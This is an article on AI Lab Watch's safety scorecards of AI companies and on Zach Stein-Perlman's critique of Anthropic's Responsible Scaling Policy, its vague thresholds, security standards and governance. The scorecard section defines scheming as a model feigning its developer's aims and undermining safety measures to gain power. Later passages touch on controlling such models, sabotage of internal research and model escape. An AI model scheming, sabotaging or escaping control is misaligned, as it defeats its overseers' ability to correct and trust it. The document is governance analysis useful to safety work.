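# AI Lab Watch and Zach Stein-Perlman's critique of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

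## AI Lab Watch, its scorecards and the policy it examined

AI Lab Watch was a website on which Zach Stein-Perlman, a writer on AI governance, scored the companies building the most capable AI models on their preparation for the dangers of those models. He ran it, along with a newsletter of the same name, from April 2024 until September 2025. He was most concerned that future systems might cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or something about as bad and as permanent), and he chose what to score accordingly. Much of what he wrote alongside the scores was about Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and in particular about its Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP. He ranked Anthropic above its competitors but thought it was still doing far too little.

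### How the Responsible Scaling Policy works

Anthropic published the first RSP in September 2023. Its core is an if-then commitment that the company will take a stated action if a model shows a stated capability. Anthropic runs dangerous-capability evaluations to test whether a model could do something hazardous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. It also sets capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stricter safeguards. Once a model reaches a threshold, or Anthropic can no longer rule out that it has, the model needs the next tier of protection. Anthropic calls these tiers AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and they get stricter from ASL-2 to ASL-3 to ASL-4. Some safeguards protect the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's protections. Others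 stop ordinary users from getting dangerous help from the model.

The research centre GovAI explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the original policy required Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. In the executive summary of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic makes the same promise in general terms, saying it will not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels". Anthropic also made procedural promises, such as appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who carries out the policy.

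Anthropic took on these commitments by choice and still describes the RSP as a "voluntary framework" (Anthropic, 2026). Its wording has still mattered outside the company. Other developers wrote similar documents, and GovAI partly attributes frontier AI laws in California, New York and the European Union to frameworks of this kind.

The policy has also changed a good deal. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company issued version 1.0 on 19 September 2023, rewrote the policy as version 2.0 on 15 October 2024, and revised it in March and May 2025 (versions 2.1 and 2.2). Version 3.0, a much more thorough rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. The newest known version is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026. In October 2024, Anthropic wrote in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling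 Policy* that it was keeping its "core commitment" unchanged.

Stein-Perlman posted about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy on the Effective Altruism Forum the day it came out, and again the day Anthropic rewrote it. Other companies that had promised such policies faced a deadline to publish them at a summit in Paris in February 2025. About half met it, he wrote in a comment collected in *All of Zach Stein-Perlman's Comments + Replies*, and the results were "all vague and weak". He complained that a company can set its thresholds vaguely or extremely high, and can leave its evaluations unspecified or do them badly. One reader, posting as Dan H, thought this was unfair to at least one company, Elon Musk's xAI, whose draft thresholds were concrete and not especially high.

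### The scorecard of 2024

Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch on 30 April 2024. He had no funding or organisation behind him and worked alone, except that a friend did most of the web development. He collected actions that an AI company could take to make extreme risks less likely, turned them into criteria, looked for public evidence that each company was meeting them, and combined the results into a weighted score. His categories covered model deployment and training, risk assessment, alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue what their developers intend), security and internal governance.

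He had hoped the site would attract public attention. A few weeks before the launch he concluded that it wouldn't, and he put it online largely to learn from the reaction whether to continue. He thought a scorecard built for publicity would need criteria less tied to extinction risk, a credible organisation to promote it, and recognised experts who scored the companies by a fixed procedure. He expected somebody else to produce one before long.

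Some early readers thought the security scores were close to backwards, since Google has spent many years protecting valuable assets and the start-ups Stein-Perlman had placed above it have not. He shared the impression that Google's security was better but couldn't find objective criteria, checkable from public information, that would capture it. This problem comes from the method and isn't limited to security, because a company gets little credit for good practices it doesn't make public.

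One of the readers who had questioned the security scores also objected that Stein-Perlman's deployment criteria took points from a company for publishing model weights, even if its models were too weak for this to do much harm and it had assessed the risk carefully. Stein-Perlman agreed that this was a flaw. The same reader thought the scorecard gave too many points for voluntary commitments, which companies can easily break.

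Another reader wanted him to give OpenAI more credit for pledging a fifth of its computing power to its team working on the control of superhuman AI, which the reader argued was a huge commitment. Stein-Perlman replied that OpenAI had pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, for use over four years. Companies' computing power was growing exponentially, so that fixed quantity might be quite small by 2027. He was asking what was the least OpenAI could do and still keep its word. This way of reading is lawyerly and somewhat ungenerous, but it is the only one an outsider can hold a company to. He would read Anthropic's policy in the same way.

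### The scorecard of 2025 and Anthropic's 27%

On 26 May 2025 Stein-Perlman (2025), in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, announced a replacement. He had redone the content from scratch, and Lightcone, the group that runs the forum LessWrong, had designed the pages so that a visitor could click on any row, column or cell for the evidence behind it. It covered seven companies in seven categories. These were the weights and the scores of the top three companies as of 13 July 2025, with the contribution of each category to Anthropic's total worked out in the fourth column:

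| Category | Weight | Anthropic's score | Points towards Anthropic's total | DeepMind's score | OpenAI's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 11.9 | 29% | 32% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 0.6 | 8% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 9.5 | 56% | 37% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 1.4 | 4% | 5% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 0.4 | 5% | 0% |
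| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 2.8 | 13% | 32% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 0.8 | 26% | 0% |
| **Total** | **100%** | **27%** | **27.5** | **21%** | **17%** |

Each figure in the fourth column is a weight multiplied by a score. Risk assessment, for example, gives 0.27 × 44, or 11.9 points. The seven products add up to just under 27.5, which the site displayed as 27%. The same calculation gives Google DeepMind 21% and OpenAI 17%. Scores then drop sharply, to 5% for Meta, 3% each for xAI and Microsoft, and 1% for the Chinese company DeepSeek.

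Anthropic earned 21.4 of its 27.5 points, or more than three quarters, in risk assessment and safety research. Risk assessment covers testing models for dangerous capabilities. In safety research, a company earns credit for publishing its work and for helping outside researchers.

Anthropic scored almost no points in the categories about being ready for much more capable systems. Stein-Perlman used "scheming" to mean a model pretending to share its developer's aims and undermining safety measures to gain power. He wanted companies to prevent this or, failing that, to be able to catch such models and use them safely. He used "extreme security" to mean that, by the time AI was greatly speeding up research, companies would protect weights and code against top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations. Scheming and extreme security together carry a third of the weight,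 and Anthropic earned one point from them.

No other company did much better. DeepMind had the highest score in both, with 8% and 5%. In a mid-2025 newsletter issue, which survives in Reletter's *AI Lab Watch* listing, Stein-Perlman argued that companies' published plans for powerful AI reached only the third or fourth of five security levels, and that this was "very inadequate". A company that matched the best performer in each of the seven categories would have scored 29%. The low totals are therefore partly due to how much he was asking for, and Anthropic was already close to the best that anyone in the industry had managed on his list.

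The weights also fit his view of what different kinds of companies should do next. In another collected comment, Stein-Perlman wrote that a "relatively responsible" company should care most about security and control (methods for getting useful work safely out of a powerful model that might be scheming). An excellent RSP was roughly what he wanted from irresponsible companies, as a way of becoming responsible. So even a flawless RSP would not have satisfied him in Anthropic's case.

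### The argument about the numbers

When Stein-Perlman announced the new version, he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers", meaning the percentages, and mostly saw the scorecard as a collection of information. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked under the announcement why the website then had so many of them. Stein-Perlman replied that the numbers were "much better than nothing" and better than any existing substitute, and that he knew of no good way to play them down without losing real information. Oliver Habryka of Lightcone, who had helped with the design, defended them by saying that the table let visitors go straight to the places where companies differed most instead of facing a huge amount of prose.

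Anders Lindström, another commenter, asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. Nobody answered this fair question. The criteria are actions that companies can take, so a score of 100% would most naturally mean that a company was taking all of them. But on the front page of AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman warned that the criteria were not exhaustive, that some important things were hard to measure, and that the scores and weights were "largely judgment calls". He endorsed "the words more than the numbers". Anthropic's 27% therefore can't be even a rough probability that the company will avoid disaster.

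Stein-Perlman's choice of weights made little difference to the result. If all seven categories had counted equally, Anthropic would have scored about 26%, DeepMind 20% and OpenAI 15%, which is nearly the same result, with the top three in the same order. That order depends more on the scores within each category and on which categories he chose. DeepMind scored higher than Anthropic in three of them (scheming, extreme security and planning), so someone who cared only about preparation for the most dangerous systems could reasonably have ranked DeepMind first.

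### Practice, promises and the integrity page

Stein-Perlman scored what companies did against what he thought they should do. None of his seven categories measured whether a company kept its promises, so the scores didn't show whether Anthropic followed its RSP. A company that fully followed a weak policy could score badly, and one that broke a strict policy could still rank first because of its research and testing.

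Stein-Perlman kept a separate page listing what he called integrity incidents, cases of companies lying, breaking commitments or otherwise behaving in a shady way. It included a section on Anthropic and non-disparagement agreements, contracts that bar people from criticising a company. In a comment on *New page*, AI Lab Watch's announcement of the list, a reader noted that the Google DeepMind section was short and asked how much to read into that. Stein-Perlman said a bit, but with caveats. He lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, and people in his circle were especially aware of what went on at Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic also talked publicly and made commitments more than others did, which he thought was good but also meant they had more integrity incidents. He said he knew of none at xAI apart from Musk's personal affairs, because xAI never talked about safety. He added that nobody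 should conclude from this that xAI was "virtuous or trustworthy".

This is a strong selection effect. The length of a company's entry depends on how many promises it has made, how often it breaks them, and how closely people are watching. A company that makes fifty public commitments and breaks two will have a longer entry than one that has never committed to anything, though the first may well be more reliable. Stein-Perlman knew of no incidents at xAI, which later got 3% on the scorecard. He had originally wanted to compare the companies' integrity on the page but gave up because he had little confidence in his overall judgments on the subject. The same caution applies to his posts about Anthropic's RSP, because Anthropic wrote down more than most companies and so gave critics more to examine.

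### The end of the site, and other rankings

Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, and the newsletter ended the same month after twenty issues. In its last two months, he called xAI's new safety framework "dreadful" and noted that AI companies, which had previously said their models lacked dangerous capabilities, were starting to base their safety claims on safeguards instead. In the final issue, *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), he judged Anthropic much as he had in the scorecard. He rated its policy recommendations as better for safety than those of other companies, but wrote that it "basically opposes regulation that goes beyond transparency".

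There is no sign that Stein-Perlman has resumed the project. His posts from late 2025 are about political donations and the tax treatment of charitable gifts. In September 2026 his forum profile listed the site as past work and his current work as prioritisation research for longtermist philanthropy, which means working out where donors who care about the far future should give. He still takes part in online discussions of AI companies.

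The better-backed scorecards Stein-Perlman had predicted later appeared. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates how companies manage risk, paying particular attention to the policies they publish. In its 2025 round it judged no company better than "weak". Anthropic again came first, with 35%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, Meta with 22%, DeepMind with 20% and xAI with 18%. Anthropic and DeepMind both scored lower than in SaferAI's first round. Stein-Perlman gave xAI only 3% that year. Part of the reason is probably that he mostly graded what companies did, and it is easier to write a plausible policy than to carry one out.

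The other successor, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), is broader. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, gave letter grades to nine companies. Anthropic got a C+ (2.66 grade points), OpenAI a C (2.28) and DeepMind a C (2.01). Meta came next with a D+, and three companies, including xAI, failed. Anthropic got a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for "existential safety", a pattern similar to its results in Stein-Perlman's table. The agreement between the three rankings is some evidence that Anthropic really was ahead, but it is weaker evidence than three independent judgments would be, because a company that publishes a lot gives every grader more to credit.

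The index also shows that a high ranking has little to do with keeping promises. Anthropic kept its C+ from the previous winter in the same edition in which the Future of Life Institute reported that even the industry's safety leaders were "retreating from prior commitments", and named Anthropic first among them.

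## Vague wording and discretion in the October 2024 policy

An if-then commitment in Anthropic's policy is binding when an outsider can tell from the published text whether the condition has been met and whether the company has done what it promised. For example, a promise to pause training if a model passes half of a fixed list of tasks would be binding. A promise to protect a model adequately once it looks dangerous enough would be much less binding, because the company decides what counts as "dangerous enough" and "adequate".

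Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, had already proposed a way to check for this in *The Checklist* (2024), an essay on what the company would have to get right. He called it the "LeCun Test", after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher then at Meta who thinks fears of AI catastrophe are overblown. Anthropic's policy passes if another developer could adopt a copy of it, put someone in charge of it who considers the worries behind it mostly nonsense, and still behave safely, or at least fail in a "very visible and accountable way". Bowman was giving his own opinion and presented the test as something to aim for. He also warned that, while a policy that is too vague earns little trust, one that is too detailed too early can commit a company to expensive work that turns out not to matter.

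The test is fair here because Anthropic wanted other companies to copy its approach. In the October rewrite of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the company called its view of risk governance "exportable" and said it hoped to set an industry standard.

### From listed safeguards to a case for safety

Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, argued that the new text was inconsistent with wanting to pass the LeCun test. His first premise was that Anthropic had replaced specific safeguards with a duty to show that its safeguards were good enough. The two documents support this. In 2023 Anthropic expected world-class experts to spend at least "many dozens of hours" on each topic trying to get dangerous help from an ASL-3 model before it was deployed. It also promised to keep records of the model's inputs and outputs for at least 30 days. In 2024 Anthropic instead listed seven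 criteria, including a convincing map of the threats, several layers of defence and quick repair of any breach. It added in a footnote that it wasn't trying to specify the number of hours, the testers' level of access or the pass mark.

His second premise was that Anthropic decides for itself whether it has met the criteria. Staff write a report arguing that the safeguards suffice, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination". Before going ahead, they share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors. Where the policy is unintentionally ambiguous, one of the same two executives decides what it means.

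Stein-Perlman concluded that the text did little to constrain Anthropic, and that nearly everything now depended on procedure, which he thought weak. He called the first change "OK" in itself, since it is hard to work out the exact safeguards, and how to verify them, in advance. But he objected to combining loose requirements with a procedure in which two executives decide.

Anthropic had loosened its rules for testing models in much the same way. It no longer had to run tests specified in advance, use a set amount of computing power for elicitation (the prompting, tools and fine-tuning that bring out a model's full ability), or aim for a sixfold safety margin between its tests and the real danger. Instead, it had to make a case that a model was far enough below each threshold. Anthropic said that preset tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often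 for the board to approve each one.

The first version also left room for judgement. If a model failed a safety test, Anthropic had to pause training, but it could then conclude that the test had been too cautious. To resume training, it had to write new tests and amend the policy, which required the board's approval. The October 2024 policy removed that step and left the judgement with the two executives. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* was harsher than Stein-Perlman, calling the result "almost maximally flexible" and pointing out that a chief executive has a huge incentive to decide in favour of deployment.

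A sceptic in charge of this policy could have staff sketch the threats, write a thin report and approve it. It is less clear whether the policy meets the other half of Bowman's test, that failure be visible. Anthropic promised to publish summaries of its reports when it deploys a model, so outsiders might notice a poor argument, but they would see only a summary, and only once the model was out. Stein-Perlman's complaint was about what the wording would allow, and he did not expect Anthropic itself to act like the imagined sceptic.

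### Checks done "routinely"

The timing of tests is a small example of the problem. In 2023 Anthropic promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. The October 2024 policy kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the interval from three months to six. Anthropic said the shorter interval had forced its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones.

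Stein-Perlman thought relying on test results up to six months old was fine for the time being. He would be uncomfortable with this once models were more dangerous and progress was faster, and would then rather see the final model tested before release. He acknowledged that this would be expensive, delay releases and tempt companies to rush.

Stein-Perlman objected to the word "routinely". Anthropic now promised to carry out preliminary assessments "routinely", and a comprehensive assessment is due only once one of these finds that a model has reached the fourfold or six-month mark. Suppose that "routinely" means every two months, and that one check falls 5.5 months after the last comprehensive assessment. Six months haven't passed, so Anthropic doesn't have to start full testing until the next check, at 7.5 months. More generally, if checks are *g* months apart, full testing can begin almost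 6 + *g* months after the previous round.

However, Anthropic also wrote in the policy that the testing and the decision should "ideally" be finished within about a month of the model reaching the mark. In the example, that would be at about seven months, before the full testing has begun. But "ideally" doesn't commit Anthropic to much either.

Evan Hubinger, who works on Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team and had been involved in the update, replied that he didn't understand the complaint, because he read the policy as already promising what Stein-Perlman wanted, a comprehensive assessment at least every six months. Another commenter thought the change was meant to specify when testing starts instead of when it ends, since nobody knows beforehand how long it will take, and attributed "routinely" to unlucky drafting. Stein-Perlman agreed that Anthropic surely intended no more than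 six months, and invited it to say so in one plain sentence. His main annoyance was that such wording made it harder to state what Anthropic had "clearly committed to" when he compared companies. The safety concern is minor, but the criticism of the drafting is a good one, because Hubinger had helped with the policy and still took it to promise more than it did.

### The 1000x threshold

The October 2024 policy introduced a threshold for AI research and development. A model reaches it by fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or by causing a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which Anthropic defined as two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace in one year. A model that reaches the threshold requires at least ASL-3 security.

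Anthropic estimated that pace by multiplying three yearly growth factors: 4.2 for the computing power used in training, 2.8 for more efficient algorithms, and an informally estimated 3 for improvements made after training. The result was that the best model's effective compute had been growing about 35-fold a year. Over two years, that compounds to 35 × 35, or 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to about 1000.

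Stein-Perlman listed several doubts in a footnote and called them small. Effective compute can't be observed directly, so researchers infer it from noisy benchmark results, and Anthropic described how to track it as an open research question. If progress is speeding up, the current pace will already exceed 1000-fold a year by the time Anthropic has observed a 1000-fold gain over the past year. The definition partly addresses this because a projected gain also counts, but projections require more judgement.

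He also points out that if AI speeds up research but companies add computing power no faster than before, research other than adding computing power would have to go about 2.7 times as fast, not just twice as fast, before a model crossed the line. Computing power would still contribute its factor of 4.2, so everything else would have to supply 1,225 ÷ 4.2, or about 290, in a year. Everything else normally contributes 2.8 × 3, or 8.4, a year. At that rate, reaching 290 would take about 2.7 years, because 8.4 raised to the power 2.7 is a little over 300.

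He also suspected that the estimate of 3 for improvements after training was too high, and that growth might slow anyway, though he said he didn't know and had asked the research group Epoch. Squaring the yearly rate magnifies any error in it. With a factor of 2 instead of 3, the yearly rate falls to about 23.5 and the threshold to about 550, less than half what the original factors give.

In practice Anthropic could put off most of these difficulties. It counted the threshold as ruled out if a model couldn't yet do a wide range of software tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours. The 1000x figure would start to matter once models passed that checkpoint.

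The threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons has no such number. A model reaches it if it can "significantly" help people with a basic scientific background to obtain or use these weapons, compared with what they could find online in 2023. Anthropic admitted it was unsure where to draw the line. It kept a list of the specific abilities that would worry it, but treated the list as sensitive and planned to share it only with bodies such as government AI safety institutes. There are good reasons for secrecy about weapons, but it means the public can't check whether a model has reached the threshold.

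### If a rival goes first

Under the October 2024 policy, Anthropic might not apply the matching safeguards even if everyone agreed that a model had crossed a threshold. A footnote covered the case in which another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent protections, and so poses a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add only a little to the danger, and said it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including its own systems, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

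The 2023 version had a narrower exception. Anthropic could imagine loosening its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. It also refused to judge its own models acceptable by comparison with other companies' dangerous ones, because this would invite a "race to the bottom". That rule covered how to classify models, and Anthropic kept a version of it in the fixed 2023 baseline for weapons. But the reasoning in the new footnote, that one more dangerous model adds little when others exist, is close to what Anthropic had ruled out.

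Stein-Perlman thought the idea behind the footnote was fine but wanted its wording to separate two situations. In the first, Anthropic stays behind a reckless leader and adds little risk. In the second, it tries to win the race, and he thought the size of its own contribution to the risk shouldn't then be the deciding factor. In his view, a responsible company competing with irresponsible ones should accept creating substantial risk itself if that lowers the total. He also wanted Anthropic to plan a much louder warning about the huge risks it was taking, for instance by stating how many deaths a year it expected to cause, and to explain that only the greater danger of doing nothing could justify them.

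His second change would widen the exception in one respect, by letting Anthropic add a lot of risk rather than a little. The more prominent admission would offset this by making the exception embarrassing to use. As the policy is written, Anthropic could use the exception after making an acknowledgement and doing some lobbying, and it would judge for itself whether a rival's protections were equivalent.

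The footnote became more important later. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) defended the 2026 rewrite and said Anthropic had "always" warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adhere to similar ones. He granted that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was binding itself to the mast. His "always" fits the 2024 text better than the 2023 text, where the exception was for emergencies. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a separate appendix for commitments related to competitors.

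### SaferAI's charge

The ratings nonprofit SaferAI criticised the 2024 rewrite more broadly than Stein-Perlman had. It argued that Anthropic had replaced precise thresholds and safeguards with descriptions of what it hoped to achieve, and was in effect asking the public to trust it. SaferAI had expected the policy to become more specific as the field matured. Its main example was the first version's rule that a model needed ASL-3 protection if it passed 50% of a set of tasks testing whether it could act and copy itself without human help. SaferAI contrasted this rule with the new threshold for AI research, and warned that Anthropic could change the criteria as models improved.

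Stein-Perlman went through the charge item by item and agreed with about half of it:

| Part of the policy | Did he think it was weaker? |
|---|---|
| Threshold for AI research | Yes, the new threshold is much higher |
| Threshold for weapons | Not really, though it may leave out moderately sophisticated non-state groups |
| ASL-3 safeguards on deployment | Yes; the changes aren't huge, but the new standard doesn't mean much |
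| ASL-3 security | No, but both versions are quite vague |

He agreed that the policy had become vaguer overall, but denied that the old one had been precise. In 2023 Anthropic had called its five autonomy tasks examples and placeholders that would almost certainly change, so the 50% was an exact share of a list that wasn't settled. A later argument over whether Anthropic had followed its policy centered on the same passage. SaferAI's example also compares two different abilities. The closer successor to the old rule is the checkpoint of two-to-eight-hour tasks, which is plainly weaker. Reaching it leads to more testing and faster preparation but no longer automatically triggers stricter safeguards. Anthropic defended this change by saying it had come to believe that abilities at that level didn't require ASL-3.

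### Security, and a change of mind

On security Stein-Perlman was at first harsher than his "no" suggests. These are the main differences between the two ASL-3 standards for protecting model weights:

| | September 2023 | October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attackers | Non-state attackers are unlikely to succeed | Strong protection against a named list, from hacktivists and criminal gangs to corporate spies and employees |
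| States | Can't steal the weights without significant expense | In scope only if they use broad, untargeted methods |
| Measures | Several people must approve sensitive actions; staff reach weights through managed interfaces, not downloads; limits on queries per set of credentials | A threat model, and controls in line with industry frameworks |
| Staff | Funding for "substantial capacity" | Roughly 5–10% of employees |
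| Checking | A dedicated security red team | Plans for audits, including independent testing |

He wrote that Anthropic had abandoned various specifics and that the new standard was "very far from passing the LeCun test". He thought it read more like talk about security themes than a commitment to do anything in particular. He was also unimpressed by the staffing figure, since Anthropic had said in May that about 8% of its employees already worked on security or related areas. In 2023, Anthropic had also promised to publish a fuller list of its measures after the research organisation RAND published a report on securing model weights. RAND's report came out in May 2024, but Stein-Perlman noted that Anthropic never published the list.

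Some of this applies equally to the old standard, where Anthropic itself used the phrase "security themes". On the other hand, his verdict that security hadn't become weaker seems too generous. The first version promised some defence against states, while the second put state programmes that specifically target Anthropic out of scope. (Anthropic changed the ASL-3 security standard again in May 2025.)

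Stein-Perlman also pointed out that the 2023 rules were about "containment", which covered both a model escaping by itself and somebody stealing it, while the 2024 rules were only about security. He conceded that this made little practical difference at ASL-3. But he overstated things when he wrote that the new policy had nothing on models escaping, scheming or how to control them, apart from a passing mention of autonomous replication. Anthropic addressed scheming when it said it expected to require a strong case about the risk of models pursuing misaligned goals once they reach the AI research threshold, though this was only an expectation.

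Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to the comment on security. He agreed that the new standard had lost specifics, but thought it was much clearer about which attackers Anthropic had to keep out and how it should validate its defences. He found it less vague than the old standard on the most important points. He also agreed that it would fail the LeCun test, because he thought its guidance on auditing wasn't precise enough.

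Stein-Perlman then added to his comment that he had changed his mind. He still wished that strong commitments to particular safeguards were the best choice, but he now thought they would lead a company to waste resources, because nobody knew yet which safeguards would be most worth having. He thought broader commitments were better, and that strong versions of them required outside auditing. This is close to Bowman's warning about too much detail too early, and it removes the main reason for preferring the 2023 security text.

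Stein-Perlman liked the non-binding descriptions of planned ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic published alongside the rewritten policy. He thought any company that wouldn't commit to specifics should publish similar descriptions, and he tentatively thought the plans themselves were good. He also welcomed the few concrete minimums left in the policy, such as a promise that testers would at least fine-tune a model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often.

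After changing his mind, Stein-Perlman no longer objected much to the missing list of safeguards. He still objected that Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the safeguards are good enough, with no outside auditor to contradict them.

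## Who can change the policy and who checks it

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, who judge the company's safeguards, also propose any changes to the policy. The board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic set out this procedure in version 2.1 of the policy, and it is unchanged in version 3.4. The Trust cannot veto changes, and nobody else outside the company has a say. Anthropic also promises to publish every new version with a log of the differences. In 2025 it promised to do this before a change took effect, but version 3.4 allows publication on the same day.

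This procedure slows changes and makes them visible, but it can't stop a board that wants them. Critics accused Anthropic of using it quietly just as a rule was about to constrain the company, and cited two examples from May 2025.

### The insider exclusion

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections, because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. The ASL-3 security standard listed Anthropic's own employees among the people who might try to steal model weights. The new version changed a footnote about them:

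| | Version 2.1 (31 March 2025) | Version 2.2 (14 May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic would guard against | "most insider risk" | "basic insider risk" |
| Whom it left out | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
| Who counts as sophisticated | No definition | Anyone who has lasting access to "systems that process model weights", or can request temporary access |

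Anthropic's new definition of a "sophisticated" insider depends only on access, not on skill as the word would normally suggest. It therefore includes a junior engineer who is allowed to request an hour on the right system.

Ryan Greenblatt pointed out the change the day after the release. He said outsiders couldn't tell how many employees had such access, but guessed it might be a large share. He thought this mattered for outside attacks too, because criminals often break in by hacking an employee and using that person's access. A company that many of its employees could steal from may therefore not be "highly protected" against organised crime, which the standard still required.

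Greenblatt also asked whether Anthropic had broken its policy before changing it. The policy required ASL-3 security as soon as Anthropic decided it couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold. If the measures it had ready met only the new standard, Anthropic might have been in breach until the policy changed on 14 May. Greenblatt listed some innocent explanations. Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep up, or a late security assessment might have found a gap that Anthropic covered for a few days. It might also have made the decision about Opus 4 only after the policy changed, though he hoped not, since that would have been at most eight days before release. He wanted to know what had triggered the change and why Anthropic believed it had complied throughout.

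Stein-Perlman went further a few months later in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. He called the exclusion dubious and wrote that Anthropic had added it just before the company had to meet the standard, "presumably because Anthropic couldn't meet the old standard".

Anthropic's explanation in the policy's changelog covers the danger but not the timing. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a trick that gets past a model's safeguards) than through theft, so the few employees capable of theft would add little to the risk. For the AI research threshold, it was worried about models sabotaging work inside the company, which doesn't require theft. Greenblatt disagreed on both points. He argued that someone might steal a valuable model for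 reasons other than weapons and it could then spread widely, and that a thief could use a model capable of research to speed up a less careful AI project.

Stein-Perlman was guessing when he wrote "presumably", but some evidence for his guess appeared in February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy that month, wrote that people had disagreed about what ASL-3 security was supposed to achieve. Some thought it meant that even technical staff with authorised access to the weights couldn't steal them, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thought Anthropic probably met. Stein-Perlman was therefore probably right on the strict reading of the old footnote. This doesn't establish a breach, because "most insider risk" was loose enough for Anthropic to have read it as the lower standard.

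Anthropic listed the change on its public update page, with a link to a copy of the policy with every alteration marked, and Greenblatt thanked the company for keeping such a page. But Anthropic played the change down by calling it "a minor revision" and not mentioning on the page that a model was about to need the standard. Greenblatt didn't think somewhat weaker security for Opus 4 was a big deal, and he added that other companies' security commitments were worse. He was more concerned about how much outsiders had to take on trust.

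### The promise to define ASL-4

The journalist Garrison Lovely, not Stein-Perlman, made the second charge. In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published in Obsolete on the day of the Opus 4 release, Lovely recalled that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic had now reached ASL-3, and Lovely wrote that its current policy didn't publicly define ASL-4.

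An Anthropic employee replied online that this was false. The policy already contained the ASL-4 thresholds, and Anthropic had tested Opus 4 against them before release. The weapons threshold, for example, was the ability to substantially help a moderately resourced state programme, such as by raising a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to nearly the level of a world-class state weapons team.

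Lovely added Anthropic's response to the article but answered that the 2023 promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model getting close to the threshold, and that these were missing. Both sides were partly right, since Anthropic had written down which abilities would call for ASL-4 but not the tests it had promised, and it had said little about what ASL-4 protection would consist of.

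Lovely also had to correct the claim about secrecy. Anthropic had dropped the promise openly in the changelog of version 2.1, saying that thresholds don't naturally come in neat levels. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. But the summary on Anthropic's update page mentioned only the new promise, so a reader who relied on it would have thought Anthropic had taken on an extra commitment.

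A spokesperson rejected Lovely's suggestion that the company could update its commitments at any time and pointed to the role of the board and the Trust. How reassuring this is depends on how independent the Trust is.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Stein-Perlman had examined that question a year earlier, in AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (May 2024). Anthropic planned for the Trust to elect a majority of the board through a special class of shares. But a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and Anthropic hadn't published the threshold. He argued that if a few big investors such as Amazon and Google held much of the stock, they might reach it easily. The threat alone could keep the trustees from doing anything investors disliked.

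He also took Anthropic's silence as a sign that the terms were weak, since he could hardly imagine another reason why publishing them would hurt the company. He wanted to see the agreement, but he wasn't asking for an all-powerful Trust and thought there might be good reasons for somebody to have power over it.

One commenter thought "powerless" was a huge overstatement, arguing that a simple majority of shareholders can normally control a company, so a body that only a supermajority can override has real, if limited, power. This commenter put the chance that investors could trivially block the Trust below 5%. Stein-Perlman replied that investors could still "hold an axe over the Trust", and that his title said "maybe". Another reader suggested that the terms might be secret because they were strong, and Anthropic didn't want to alarm investors who had just watched OpenAI's board dismiss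 its chief executive. Stein-Perlman doubted this because Anthropic sometimes boasted of the Trust's independence.

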